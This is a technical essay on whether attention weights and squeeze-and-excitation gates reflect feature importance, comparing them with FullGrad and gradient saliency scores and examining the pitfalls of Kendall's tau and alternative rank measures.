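Srinivas and Fleuret ran two main tests. The first used VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, on the ImageNet validation images. They blacked out the pixels each method ranked least salient and measured how much the score of the network's top class changed. A good method should cause little change, because the pixels it ranks lowest shouldn't matter. FullGrad caused the smallest change, ahead of Grad-CAM, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients.

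The FullGrad researchers first tried the more common test, which removes the most salient pixels. Several methods then looked no better than random removal, because scattered black dots create sharp edges that disrupt the network's predictions. Removing the least salient pixels first reduces this problem, but it rewards a method for recognising unimportant background. The test therefore provides little evidence that a method ranks the important regions correctly, which matters here because a rank correlation depends on the whole ranking.

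The second test, remove-and-retrain, does remove the most salient pixels. Srinivas and Fleuret deleted them from every image in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and trained a new nine-layer network on what was left. If the deleted pixels were crucial, the new network should do badly. Deleting the pixels that FullGrad ranked highest lowered accuracy more than deleting those ranked highest by the other methods, averaged over three runs. As Srinivas and Fleuret note, the new network can learn from cues that the original ignored, including the positions of the missing pixels, so the test measures partly what the images contain and partly what the original network used.

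Two smaller experiments on handwritten digits tested the absolute value. In digit flipping, the aim is to turn an 8 into a 3 by deleting the pixels that favour 8 over 3, and the score is the change in the network's log-odds between the two digits. The other experiment repeated the removal of the least salient pixels, and the table gives its results for a removal fraction of 0.7. Neither version of FullGrad used rescaling here.

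| Method | Digit flipping (higher is better) | Pixel removal (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.41 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 11.92 | 0.52 |
| Integrated gradients | 10.81 | 0.004 |
| FullGrad | 8.26 | 0.08 |
| FullGrad without absolute values | 12.93 | 0.34 |

Keeping the signs moved FullGrad from fourth place to first in digit flipping, which makes sense because that task depends on distinguishing evidence for a digit from evidence against it. The best average in digit flipping was 12.93 with a spread of 18.20, so FullGrad's small lead over plain gradients may be noise. Keeping the signs made the pixel-removal results worse, so the best version of FullGrad still seems to depend on the task. It isn't obvious which version is appropriate for a comparison with gates, which are never negative.

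Later evaluations are less favourable. *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Method* (2021) reports a user study with VGG-16 and photographs of birds, in which accuracy on the main task was 23.7 per cent with FullGrad and 43.9 per cent with Grad-CAM. FullGrad still got the highest rating for consistency, at 4.51, and in 61 per cent of responses participants strongly agreed that its explanations were consistent. These results don't settle whether the maps are faithful, because they concern what people can do with them.

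Mehri and colleagues' patch-hiding test is closer to a test of faithfulness. Averaged over seven vision transformers, uncorrected FullGrad+ scored 40.6, compared with 25.4 for random scores and 64.2 for the corrected version. On the six models with raw attention weights available, those weights averaged 42.6 and uncorrected FullGrad+ averaged 40.1. So in networks where the decomposition fails, attention weights can do slightly better than the saliency method meant to check them. Layer normalisation caused most of the damage in these models. Standard squeeze-and-excitation networks don't use it, so FullGrad should work better in the network that Ye and colleagues studied.

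More recent work has mostly questioned the tests themselves. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that existing tests that alter pixels often fail to distinguish established saliency methods from random maps, much as Srinivas and Fleuret had noticed in 2019. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, reports that some methods do well when the most relevant pixels are removed first but badly when the least relevant are, even with retraining. FullGrad did best in both orders, though on different datasets and with different tests. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), the results also depend on the size of the removed pieces, what replaces them, and whether the test tracks the predicted or the correct class.

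All of this evidence concerns pixels and patches. A researcher could validate channel scores by switching off channels in order of their FullGrad score and checking whether the prediction changes faster than it does with a random order. Ye and colleagues do not report such a check, so we don't know whether the channel scores they compared with the gates were accurate.

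## Why an attention weight is only part of a feature's contribution

A gate multiplies its channel's values, and later layers multiply the result by their own weights. The channel's contribution to the output depends on its values, the gate and the later weights, so gates and saliency scores can rank the channels differently even when both work as designed.

### The gate as one factor in a product

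Suppose that a channel has only one position. Let u be its activation (its value before gating), s its gate, and g the gradient of the network's output with respect to the gated value s·u. Gradient times input for the gated channel is then

contribution = s·u·g

A real channel has many positions that all share one gate, s, so the channel's contribution is s times the sum of u·g over those positions. That sum is also the derivative of the output with respect to the gate. If the sum is 8, raising the gate by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.08.

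Here is an invented example with four channels:

| Channel | Gate | Remaining factor | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 8 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 4 | 2.16 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 2 | 1.12 |

Channel 1 has the smallest gate but the largest contribution, and channel 4 has the largest gate but the third-largest contribution. Kendall's tau between gates and contributions is −0.33, while their cosine similarity is 0.81.

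Each gate scales its channel as intended, but the largest gate is only 12 per cent larger than the smallest. The gates can therefore reverse the order of two channels only if the channels' remaining factors are within 12 per cent of each other. Those factors differ by up to eight times, so they determine the ranking.

When gates vary this little, correlating them with contributions mostly tests whether channels with large remaining factors also get large gates. A network has no obvious need for that, because larger filter weights can also make a channel count for more. The gates may work more like adjustments. If every channel in the example had the average gate of 0.53, the contributions would be 4.24, 0.53, 2.12 and 1.06. The actual gates change these by −0.24, −0.01, +0.04 and +0.06, and these changes happen to rank the channels in the same order as the gates do.

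Ye and colleagues define importance by how far performance drops when a feature is unavailable, and removing a channel removes the whole product, not just the gate. In the example, the drop is roughly 4.00 for channel 1 and 1.12 for channel 4. The gate is also only one of three factors in FullGrad's bias-gradient when the network adds a bias b before the gate and the gate stays fixed. The bias-gradient is then s·b multiplied by the summed gradients.

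### Fixed gates and responsive gates

The formula s·u·g treats the gate as a constant, but a change in one channel can change every gate in the layer. With one position per channel, the full derivative for channel i is

∂f/∂uᵢ = sᵢgᵢ + Σₖ uₖgₖ·∂sₖ/∂uᵢ

The term sᵢgᵢ is the direct effect, and the sum covers the effect of channel i on every gate, including its own. Suppose increasing channel 2's activation by 10 per cent also raises channel 1's gate from 0.50 to 0.51 and changes nothing else. The direct effect on the output is 0.052, and the effect through channel 1's gate is 0.01 × 8 = 0.08. Including the gate effect raises channel 2's score from 0.52 to 1.32 and moves it from last place to third.

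Holding the gates fixed, as Jain and Wallace did with attention weights, shows how much each channel contributed given the gates the network computed for this image. Letting gradients flow through the gates shows how the output would respond if a channel changed and the gates changed with it. Fixed gates are better for a comparison with the gates themselves, because each score then covers only what the channel itself supplied. Letting gradients flow is better for finding which parts of the image mattered, since a region can matter by opening a gate elsewhere. Standard software lets gradients flow unless the user blocks them, and Ye and colleagues don't state which version they used.

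The side effects on other gates can be widespread because the squeeze-and-excitation bottleneck makes every gate depend on the same few intermediate numbers. *ECA-Net* (2019), which proposes a simpler gating module, points out that this makes the link between a channel and its gate indirect. In its ImageNet tests, a 50-layer network's accuracy rose only slightly, from 77.07 per cent when each gate depended only on its own channel's average to 77.42 per cent when each gate used a linear combination of all the averages.

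### How much gates vary in trained networks

The other factors in a feature's contribution dominate the ranking only where the gates are close together. How close they are varies between layers and networks. *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* plots average gates at several depths of a 50-layer network, using 50 images from each of four classes. Near the output, one module has most of its gates close to 1, and the next has a similar pattern of gates for every class, with modest differences in scale. Removing all the final-stage modules raised the top-5 error rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. In the later layers, the gates also vary between images of the same class.

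*Studying squeeze-and-excitation used in CNN for speaker verification* (2021) reports a similar trend in a 34-layer network that recognises voices. The gates were nearly identical for all speakers in the first stage and clearly different in the fourth. Yet the modules worked very well when used only in the first two stages, where the gates depend least on the speaker. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that gates help by picking out what matters in a particular input.

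Some measurements found gates that barely differ between channels. *GPCA* (2020), which promotes a rival module, reports that squeeze-and-excitation gates had similar values for more than half of the channels. Chang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *UCP*, examined a slightly modified module in a 56-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. The gates varied widely in the last stage, but four of the nine modules in the middle stage always produced 0.5. That is the sigmoid of zero, so the trained layers in those modules probably contributed nothing, and each module just halved its channels. In a 164-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, the gates instead spread over most of the range from 0 to 1 in the middle stage and were more stable in the last.

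A rank correlation is meaningless in a module where every gate equals 0.5. Huang and colleagues found gates that differ between channels but stay the same for every image. *ASR* (2023), which describes the same method, shows this pattern in networks with 83 and 164 layers, on CIFAR-100 and STL-10, and under several training settings. Ranking these gates is also a problem, because the filter can absorb a constant gate, which makes the gate's size arbitrary. For example, a channel contributes 4 whether its gate is 0.5 and the remaining factor is 8, or its gate is 1 and the remaining factor is 4, but its place in the gate ranking can change completely.

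### Gates as a guide to pruning

Pruning makes a network smaller by removing whole channels. If gates measure importance, removing the channels with the smallest gates should do little harm, and researchers can check this without relying on a saliency method. They usually average each gate over the training images first, because pruning removes a channel for every image.

Yamamoto and Maeno (2018), in *PCAS*, added attention modules to trained networks and used the averaged weights to choose which channels to remove. Their modules used a softmax to make the channels compete and left the original network unchanged during training. They worked better than ordinary sigmoid gates. Yamamoto and Maeno argue that a well-trained network works best with every sigmoid gate near one, so the averages hardly differ. With the softmax version, they removed 51.2 per cent of the parameters of a 50-layer ResNet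 and lost only 0.04 points of ImageNet accuracy. Attention weights can evidently identify removable channels when the module forces the weights to differ.

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Channel Pruning Guided by Spatial and Channel Attention for DNNs*, compared squeeze-and-excitation gates with two common pruning criteria: the total size of a filter's weights and the scale that batch normalisation applies to the channel. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for VGG-16, which scored 93.04 per cent before pruning. All the pruned networks had further training to recover accuracy.

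| Parameters removed (%) | Filter weights | Normalisation scale | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32.3 | 93.25 | 93.35 | 93.43 |
| 49.5 | 92.98 | 93.01 | 92.09 |
| 80.0 | 92.13 | 92.78 | 92.89 |
| 95.7 | 88.90 | 89.79 | 90.11 |

Across two networks and two datasets, the gates did better than the filter weights in 12 of 14 comparisons and better than the normalisation scales in 10 of 14. The differences are mostly below one percentage point, and Liu and colleagues report no error bars and no comparison with random pruning. Still, averaged gates seem to contain some information about which channels to keep. Filter weights and normalisation scales both affect the size of the activation, which is part of the remaining factor, so an obvious next step would be to multiply them by the gates, but none of these pruning studies reports doing so.

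The results from Chang and colleagues are weaker evidence, although they look better. They used gates to remove 68 per cent of VGG-16's parameters and then retrained the smaller network from scratch. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.75 per cent, compared with 93.55 per cent for the original. Retraining discards the weights of the surviving channels, so the new network keeps only the number of channels in each layer, and it makes no difference which ones the gates selected. When they kept the weights and trained further, accuracy was only 91.57 per cent.

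*Multifractal Recalibration of Neural Networks for Medical Imaging Segmentation* (2025) reports no strong evidence that channel attention suppresses uninformative channels, at least in the models where attention improved the results. In one of the most accurate models, the attention gates suppressed most channels only weakly or not at all.

Pruning evidence also concerns averages across images, whereas Ye and colleagues compared gates with saliency scores one image at a time. Gates could identify channels that are useless for every image and still fail to track how the importance of other channels changes from one image to the next.

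### Weights and value vectors in transformers

The same argument applies to softmax attention. In a transformer head, each token supplies a transformed vector, and the head adds up these vectors after multiplying each by its attention weight:

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

Here f(xⱼ) is the value vector of token j after the head's output transformation. A token with a large weight adds almost nothing if this vector is very short. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector, which equals αᵢⱼ times the length of f(xⱼ).

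Kobayashi and colleagues tested this on BERT, an early transformer language model, with 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier research had found that BERT puts very large weights on the separator token that marks the end of a passage, even though changing those weights hardly affected its predictions. The new tests showed that small vectors largely offset these large weights. For separator tokens, the Spearman correlation (the ordinary correlation between two lists of ranks) between weight and vector length was −0.69, so the largest weights tended to go with the shortest vectors. The correlation was −0.34 for the special token at the start of each passage, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

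In BERT, common words also contribute less because their vectors tend to be shorter. A word's rarity in the training text had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector, but only 0.06 with its attention weight.

For ordinary tokens, though, the weight probably determines most of the ranking. Within a head, the standard deviation of the vector lengths averaged 22 per cent of their mean. Softmax weights can differ much more than that. Scores of 2 and 1, for example, give softmax weights that differ by a factor of 2.7 but sigmoid gates that differ by a factor of only 1.2, so a softmax weight is more likely than a gate to determine the order of the products.

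Multiplying the attention weight by the vector's length still leaves out the gradient. A long vector may point in a direction that has no effect on later layers, or two long vectors may cancel each other out.

### Combining heads and layers

To combine the weights from a transformer's many heads and layers, Abnar and Zuidema introduced attention rollout in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). A common version works as follows:

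1. Average the attention weights over the heads in each layer.
2. Mix these averages half and half with the identity matrix, which gives each token a weight of 1 on itself. This represents the residual connection that carries a token's old vector past the attention layer.
3. Multiply the resulting matrices together, layer by layer.

In an example with two tokens and two identical layers, token 1 has an attention weight of 0.6 on itself and 0.4 on token 2, while token 2 has 0.2 on token 1 and 0.8 on itself. After step 2, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 for token 1, and 0.1 and 0.9 for token 2. The rollout weight of token 2 for token 1 is the sum over every route between them, 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34.

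Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the maximum flow between tokens. It is much slower, because its running time grows with the fourth power of the text length rather than the square. The survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) reports that both methods correlate better with gradient-based importance than raw attention does.

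Rollout uses only the attention weights. It ignores the lengths of the value vectors and mixes attention and the residual connection equally, regardless of how much the residual connection actually carries. It also uses no gradient, so for a given image it produces the same map whichever class the researcher wants to explain, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore interprets rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, not as the exact evolution of the network's internal vectors.

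### Attention and gradient influence in a language model

*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) measured how much the value vectors improve agreement with gradients. It computed two scores for each token in 85 documents, using the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B.

A token's attention score is the sum, over all 336 heads, of the average attention it receives from all output positions times the length of the vector that the head takes from it. The influence score measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to the token, by summing the sizes of the derivatives of the next-token scores, at the token's own position and all later ones, with respect to the token's embedding. Computing all of these derivatives takes a lot of computation, so Maiorca and colleagues estimated them with random probes at a sample of output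 positions. The gradients flow through the whole model, including its attention weights.

Position alone could make these scores agree. The model processes text from left to right, so the first token can affect every prediction and the last token only one. Both scores would then tend to be higher for early tokens, whatever the text contained. To remove this effect, Maiorca and colleagues converted the scores to ranks, divided each document into 50 slices by position, and subtracted each slice's average rank from the ranks in that slice. They then computed the Spearman correlation for each document.

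The average correlation was 0.635 with the vector lengths and 0.534 without them. It was only 0.022 when the attention and influence scores came from different documents, so the agreement depends on the text and isn't an effect of position. Adding the vector lengths, one of the missing factors, brought attention closer to the gradients, as expected from the product argument, but the weights alone agreed fairly well.

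Maiorca and colleagues explain the link by considering a single attention layer and holding its weights fixed. If head h gives token s a weight A, its part of the derivative is A·W, where W is the matrix that turns the token's vector x into the vector that the head adds to its output. Applying this derivative to x gives a vector of length A·‖Wx‖, which is exactly the weight times the vector length. With this simplification, two differences remain between the attention score and the influence score:

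- **Cancellation between heads.** The attention score adds up the lengths for the separate heads, whereas the influence score measures the size of their combined derivative. If heads push in opposite directions, the combined derivative is smaller. In four trained models, it was at most 17 per cent smaller than it would be for heads with unrelated directions. Adding up first or measuring first gave almost the same ranking of tokens, with Spearman correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, even when the calculation included changes in the attention weights.
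- **Direction.** The attention score uses only the direction of the token's actual vector, while the influence score covers all directions. The two match if the actual vector is typical and its length is roughly constant.

In a model with several layers, the derivative also includes indirect routes through other tokens. Maiorca and colleagues argue that these routes have little effect on the ranking if attention spreads evenly over the intermediate tokens. They admit this condition can't hold exactly in a model that reads from left to right, and they describe the whole derivation as heuristic.

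The Spearman correlation of 0.635 is hard to compare with the rank correlation of 0.05 for gates. Spearman correlations are usually larger than Kendall's tau on the same data, and 0.635 would correspond to a tau of roughly 0.45 if the scores were normally distributed. More importantly, Maiorca and colleagues combined all heads and looked at the model's predictions throughout a document, whereas a saliency map explains one prediction. They also measured the size of the gradient rather than gradient times input, and the correlation comes from a single small model.

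Attention may not be the main reason that attention and influence scores agree. Maiorca and colleagues also computed influence scores for four Mamba models, which have no attention mechanism, and compared them with the average attention scores of 67 other models on the same documents. The correlations were between 0.42 and 0.47, nearly as high as the 0.50 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Some words probably help any good language model predict the rest of a text more than others do, which would raise both their attention and influence scores.

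## Kendall rank correlation

Kendall's tau measures how often two lists of scores put a pair of features in the same order. It uses only this order, so the many unimportant features in a typical network can outweigh the few important ones.

### Counting pairs

A pair of features is concordant if the same feature has the higher score in both lists, and discordant if the lists disagree. With n features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If C of them are concordant, D are discordant and none are tied,

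τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Tau is 1 when the two orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. In the earlier example with four channels, the gates rise from channel 1 to channel 4, while the contributions are 4.00, 0.52, 2.16 and 1.12. That gives six pairs:

| Channels | Larger gate | Larger contribution | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 | Discordant |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 1 | Discordant |
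| 1 and 4 | 4 | 1 | Discordant |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 | Concordant |
| 2 and 4 | 4 | 4 | Concordant |
| 3 and 4 | 4 | 3 | Discordant |

Two pairs are concordant and four are discordant, so tau is (2 − 4)/6 = −0.33.

The share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2. Ye and colleagues reported a τ of 0.05, so the gates and saliency scores put 52.5 per cent of the pairs in the same order. In a layer with 64 channels, that would be about 1,058 pairs in the same order and 958 in the opposite order.

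Any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves tau unchanged. This is convenient because saliency scores have no natural scale. Tau is also the same whether the researcher ranks the gates or their sigmoid inputs.

### Tied scores

Saliency scores often contain exact ties. If a ReLU outputs zero at every position of a channel, no gradient passes back through it, so the channel's bias-gradient and its gradient times input are both zero, and all such channels tie. Gates can also tie when a network runs at low precision, because standard 16-bit numbers just below 1 are about 0.0005 apart.

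A tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant. The version called tau-a still divides by the total number of pairs, N. Tau-b, the default in the Python library SciPy, adjusts the denominator:

τ_b = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs tied in the first and second lists. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, points out that tau-b has the same form as a cosine similarity. Each list becomes a vector with one entry per pair of features. The entry is 1 or −1 depending on which feature scores higher, and 0 if they tie. Tau-b is the cosine of the two vectors.

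Tau-a and tau-b suit different purposes, as Corsi and Urbano (2024) explain in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*. Tau-a is the average result of breaking the ties at random and suits comparing a ranking with a reference. Tau-b corrects for the information lost through ties and suits comparing two rankings of equal standing. Both assume that tied items have a true order that is unknown, which doesn't really describe inactive channels, since they all contribute exactly zero.

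The choice between tau-a and tau-b can matter when values are tied. Suppose that half of 64 channels are inactive, so their saliency values are tied, and that the gates are all different and otherwise match the saliency order perfectly. Tau-a is then 0.75 and tau-b is 0.87, so neither reaches 1. If every gate has the same value, tau-b is undefined because its denominator is zero.

### What unrelated lists produce

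If two lists are unrelated and have no ties, tau averages zero, with variance

2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))

For four channels the standard deviation is 0.49, and 9 of the 24 possible orders give −0.33 or lower, so the example above is no evidence of a negative relationship. With more than about ten features, the distribution is close to normal:

| Features | Standard deviation | Middle 95% of values | Chance of 0.05 or more |
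|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.124 | −0.24 to 0.24 | 34% |
| 64 | 0.086 | −0.17 to 0.17 | 28% |
| 512 | 0.030 | −0.06 to 0.06 | 5% |
| 2,048 | 0.015 | −0.03 to 0.03 | 0.03% |

Ye and colleagues don't give the number of channels in their comparison. If they used a layer with 32 or 64 channels, as in the small network elsewhere in their paper, a correlation of 0.05 on a single image could easily be noise. With 2,048 channels, as at the end of a 50-layer ResNet, it would almost certainly not be noise, but the agreement would be just as weak.

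The share of statistically significant results is a poor measure of agreement because longer texts reach significance at a lower tau. A text of 19 tokens needs a tau of about 0.33, while a text of 179 tokens needs only about 0.10. In Jain and Wallace's tests on negative film reviews, tau was significant for 59 per cent of reviews in a dataset of short texts (19 tokens on average) and for nearly all reviews in a dataset of longer ones (179 tokens), even though the average tau was slightly lower for the longer reviews.

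### Averages over many images

Averaging tau over images reduces noise. If 10,000 images were independent samples, the average for unrelated scores in a 64-channel layer would have a standard deviation of 0.086/√10,000, or about 0.0009. An average of 0.05 would then be overwhelming evidence of some relationship, however weak.

But the images all pass through the same trained network. Gates can be nearly constant across images, as in Huang and colleagues' networks, and saliency scores can also keep a stable order if some channels have large biases. If one channel happens to have both a large gate and a large bias, it raises tau for every image. In the extreme case, where neither order ever changes, all 10,000 images produce the same tau and amount to a single comparison, with the full standard deviation of 0.086.

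Real networks fall somewhere in between. When the gates and saliency scores are unrelated, the correlation between the taus of two images is roughly the correlation between their gate orders multiplied by the correlation between their saliency orders. With invented values of 0.9 for the gates and 0.3 for the saliency scores, the product is 0.27. The average tau then has a standard deviation of about 0.086 × √0.27 = 0.045, no matter how many images the researcher adds, so an average of 0.05 could easily arise by chance. A stable gate order alone would not cause this, because if the saliency orders of different images were unrelated, the product would be zero and the taus would be independent.

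A shuffling test can account for this. The researcher reassigns the gates to different channels, using the same reassignment for all images, and recomputes the average tau. Repeating this many times shows how far from zero the average falls by chance when the images resemble each other as much as they do in the real data. Shuffling each image separately would remove that resemblance and make the result look far too certain.

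An average near zero can also hide strong relationships with opposite signs. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared methods that score how much each training document influenced a language model's output. For some pairs of methods, the average rank correlation was negligible, yet one method's scores predicted the other's pairwise rankings well. This looks contradictory because tau measures pairwise agreement.

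The prediction test probably explains this. Schoenegger and Roth fitted a separate logistic regression for each test case, and its slope could be negative, so a consistently reversed order also counted as predictable. The accuracy of such a test is close to (1 + |τ|)/2. It could therefore be 75 per cent even if tau averaged zero, with 0.5 in half of the cases and −0.5 in the other half. For gates, a histogram of tau over the images would show this pattern. Ye and colleagues plotted the distribution, and tau was near 0.05 for most of their images, so cancellation is unlikely to explain their result.

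### Why unimportant features can decide the result

Tau weights every pair of features equally, whether their scores are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.9992 and 0.9991. Most networks have many features that hardly matter, and most pairs consist of two such features.

Kendall's tau can be negative even when every attention weight is close to the word's saliency score. For example, a ten-word review might have saliency scores of 0.60 for "awful", 0.30 for "boring" and between 0.009 and 0.016 for the other eight words. The attention weights for "awful" and "boring" are the same as their saliency scores, but the other eight words have their values in reverse order. No word's weight differs from its saliency score by more than 0.007. Of the 45 word pairs, 28 consist of two unimportant words, and all 28 are discordant. The other 17 are concordant, so tau is (17 − 28)/45 = −0.24.

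Tau can also overstate agreement. Suppose the attention weights rank "awful" last and put the other nine words in the same order as the saliency scores. Only the nine pairs that include "awful" are discordant, so tau is (36 − 9)/45 = 0.60, even though "awful" has most of the importance.

Larger layers make this worse. If gates and saliency scores agree perfectly on the top two of 64 channels and order the rest at random, the expected tau is 0.06. With 512 channels, perfect agreement on the top 13 and random order for the rest gives an expected tau of 0.05. There is no evidence that this happened in the 2021 experiment, but its tau of 0.05 can't rule it out.

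Vigna found both kinds of error in rankings of about four million pages on English Wikipedia. He ranked the pages by their number of incoming links and by PageRank, which also accounts for the importance of the linking pages. The two top-20 lists had 18 pages in common, but the overall tau was 0.75, below the 0.9 that researchers usually require to treat two rankings as equivalent. Tau was 0.31 among pages with one or two incoming links, so disagreement among obscure pages lowered the overall figure.

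Two other rankings, based on the distances between pages, had a tau of 0.92 but shared no pages in their top 20. They agreed almost exactly on 89 per cent of pages, but one of them badly misplaced the rest and put nearly isolated pages at the top.

Jain and Wallace admit that irrelevant words may have lowered their correlations, but they doubt that this noise is the whole explanation. They also computed leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is removed. On most datasets, these scores agreed with gradients much better than attention agreed with either. Attention also agreed better with gradients in a simpler model that doesn't mix information between words. If noise from irrelevant words were the whole explanation, it should have lowered all of these correlations.

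This defence is reasonable but doesn't fully answer the objection. A gradient approximates the effect of a small change, so gradients and leave-one-out scores may agree even about words that hardly matter. Attention could track the important words well and still order the others arbitrarily. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this possibility, and say it would be difficult to choose how many top features to compare.

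### Shifts in pixel maps

When maps cover image positions, a small shift can also change the rank of almost every pixel. Suppose a row of six pixels has saliency scores of 9, 1, 8, 2, 7 and 3. Moving the scores one place to the right, with the last one wrapping round to the front, gives 3, 9, 1, 8, 2 and 7. The two rows would look almost identical in a large image, but their tau is −0.73. Gradient maps are often speckled in this way. The problem affects spatial attention but not gates, because the order of channels in a layer is arbitrary.

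Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* by comparing saliency maps of an image before and after a change too small for people to notice. They argue that much of the maps' apparent fragility comes from pixels moving by one or two positions within the same object. Earlier researchers had inferred that fragility from low rank correlations and low top-k overlap (the share of the k highest-scoring pixels that two maps have in common).

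They propose three changes:

- **Accept near misses.** A top pixel counts as a match if it lies in a small square window around a top pixel of the other map. The window extends w pixels in each direction, so w = 1 gives a 3 × 3 window.
- **Smooth before ranking.** To compute LENS-Kendall, they replace each pixel's score with the average over its window and then calculate tau as usual.
- **Spread out the top pixels.** They pick the highest-scoring pixel, exclude its neighbours, pick the highest remaining pixel, and so on. This prevents all the top pixels from clustering in one small region.

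For one photograph of a flower, the two maps shared only 14 per cent of their top 1,000 pixels. Using 5 × 5 pixel windows raised the overlap to 40 or 62 per cent, depending on which map had the windows. Spreading out the top pixels as well raised it to 95 or 93 per cent. For integrated gradients in a 50-layer ResNet, the average overlap after random changes to ImageNet images was 0.26. It rose to 0.71 with 7 × 7 windows, and to 0.84 when the top pixels were also spread out.

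Part of this increase is due to chance, because larger windows produce more accidental matches. In a 224 × 224 pixel image, 7 × 7 windows around 1,000 spread-out pixels cover at least about a third of the image and could cover nearly all of it. Randomly placed pixels would therefore score at least about 0.3, compared with 0.02 for ordinary top-1,000 overlap.

Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare the maps, and classified 70 per cent of the answers as agreeing with the new measure and 30 per cent as agreeing with ordinary overlap. The survey is weak support for the new measure because of how they classified the answers. They counted an answer for ordinary overlap only if the person preferred the original map, and for the new measure if the person saw no difference, found both maps relevant but dissimilar, or preferred the altered map.

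The usual chance range for tau is also invalid here because it assumes independent pixels, and neighbouring pixels are correlated. For two unrelated maps of 50,176 independent pixels (224 × 224), the standard deviation of tau would be 0.003. If a saliency map was enlarged to that size from a 7 × 7 layer, it contains only 49 separate values, and a more realistic standard deviation would be about 0.10.

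### Measures that emphasise the top of the list

Top-k overlap is the simplest alternative to tau. It assumes that only the k highest-scoring features matter and that their order is irrelevant. Two unrelated rankings of n features share a fraction k/n of their top k on average, so using the measure requires comparison with that baseline as well as a choice of k. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* compared rollout with gradient-based scores for 72 variables and found that the two methods shared some of their top six but ordered many of the other variables very differently. According to the paper, the comparison depends on the choice of six.

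Researchers can also compare the order of the top k features, even when the two lists have different features in their top k. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) gives every feature outside the top k the same rank, the average of the remaining positions. With 64 features and k = 5, that rank is 35. Two approximate methods in the study agreed strongly on the most important database columns but often diverged as k increased.

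The top k words can hold the useful part of a saliency map even when k is small. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) tested how well a network could reproduce the maps of different attribution methods, and how much each method's maps helped a translation system. Across the methods, overlap in the top three words correlated with translation quality at 0.88 to 0.97. A measure of the difference between whole maps was also tested, but its correlation was weak and unstable.

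Weighted tau uses every pair but gives more weight to those with highly ranked features. Vigna gives a feature at position r the weight 1/r and adds the weights of the two features in each pair. The pair in first and second place has a weight of 1.5, while the pair in ninth and tenth place has a weight of 0.21. The positions can come from either list, so he calculates the measure both ways and takes the average. For the Wikipedia rankings by links and PageRank, weighted tau was 0.95, compared with an ordinary tau of 0.75. For the two distance-based rankings, weighted tau was only 0.28, compared with an ordinary tau of 0.92.

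These results depend on how quickly the weights decline. With logarithmic weights, which decline more slowly, the correlation between links and PageRank was 0.76, almost the same as ordinary tau. With quadratic weights, which decline faster, it was 1.00, as were the correlations for other reasonable rankings, so the measure could not distinguish them.

Rank-biased overlap comes from Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, who designed it for incomplete lists such as search results. It calculates the overlap A_d of the top d items at every depth d and takes a weighted average:

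RBO = (1 − p)·(A₁ + p·A₂ + p²·A₃ + …)

The parameter p, called persistence, lies between 0 and 1. The formula models a person who reads down the list and continues after each item with probability p, so they read 1/(1 − p) items on average. This average is two items when p is 0.5 and five when p is 0.8.

The table applies these measures to the ten-word review. In the "small words reversed" case, attention ranks the two important words correctly and reverses the order of the rest. In the "top word last" case, it ranks "awful" last and keeps the other words in the correct order. The final column gives the average for unrelated lists.

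| Measure | Small words reversed | Top word last | Unrelated lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Weighted tau | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Top-3 overlap | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

Even weighted tau is higher for the list that misses "awful", because eight reversed words produce so many discordant pairs. Top-2 overlap and rank-biased overlap are higher for the list that has the important words right, while top-3 overlap is the same for both.

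The rank-biased overlap figures use a version for finite lists that gives identical lists a score of 1. *GUDA* (2026), a study of training data for image generators, instead stops the sum at the end of the list, so identical lists of 16 items score about 0.815 with p = 0.9. The handling of ties also affects the score. Corsi and Urbano warn that breaking ties by item number can inflate it, because items tied in both lists are put in the same order. Inactive channels should affect rank-biased overlap less than tau, since they normally tie at the bottom, where the weights are small.

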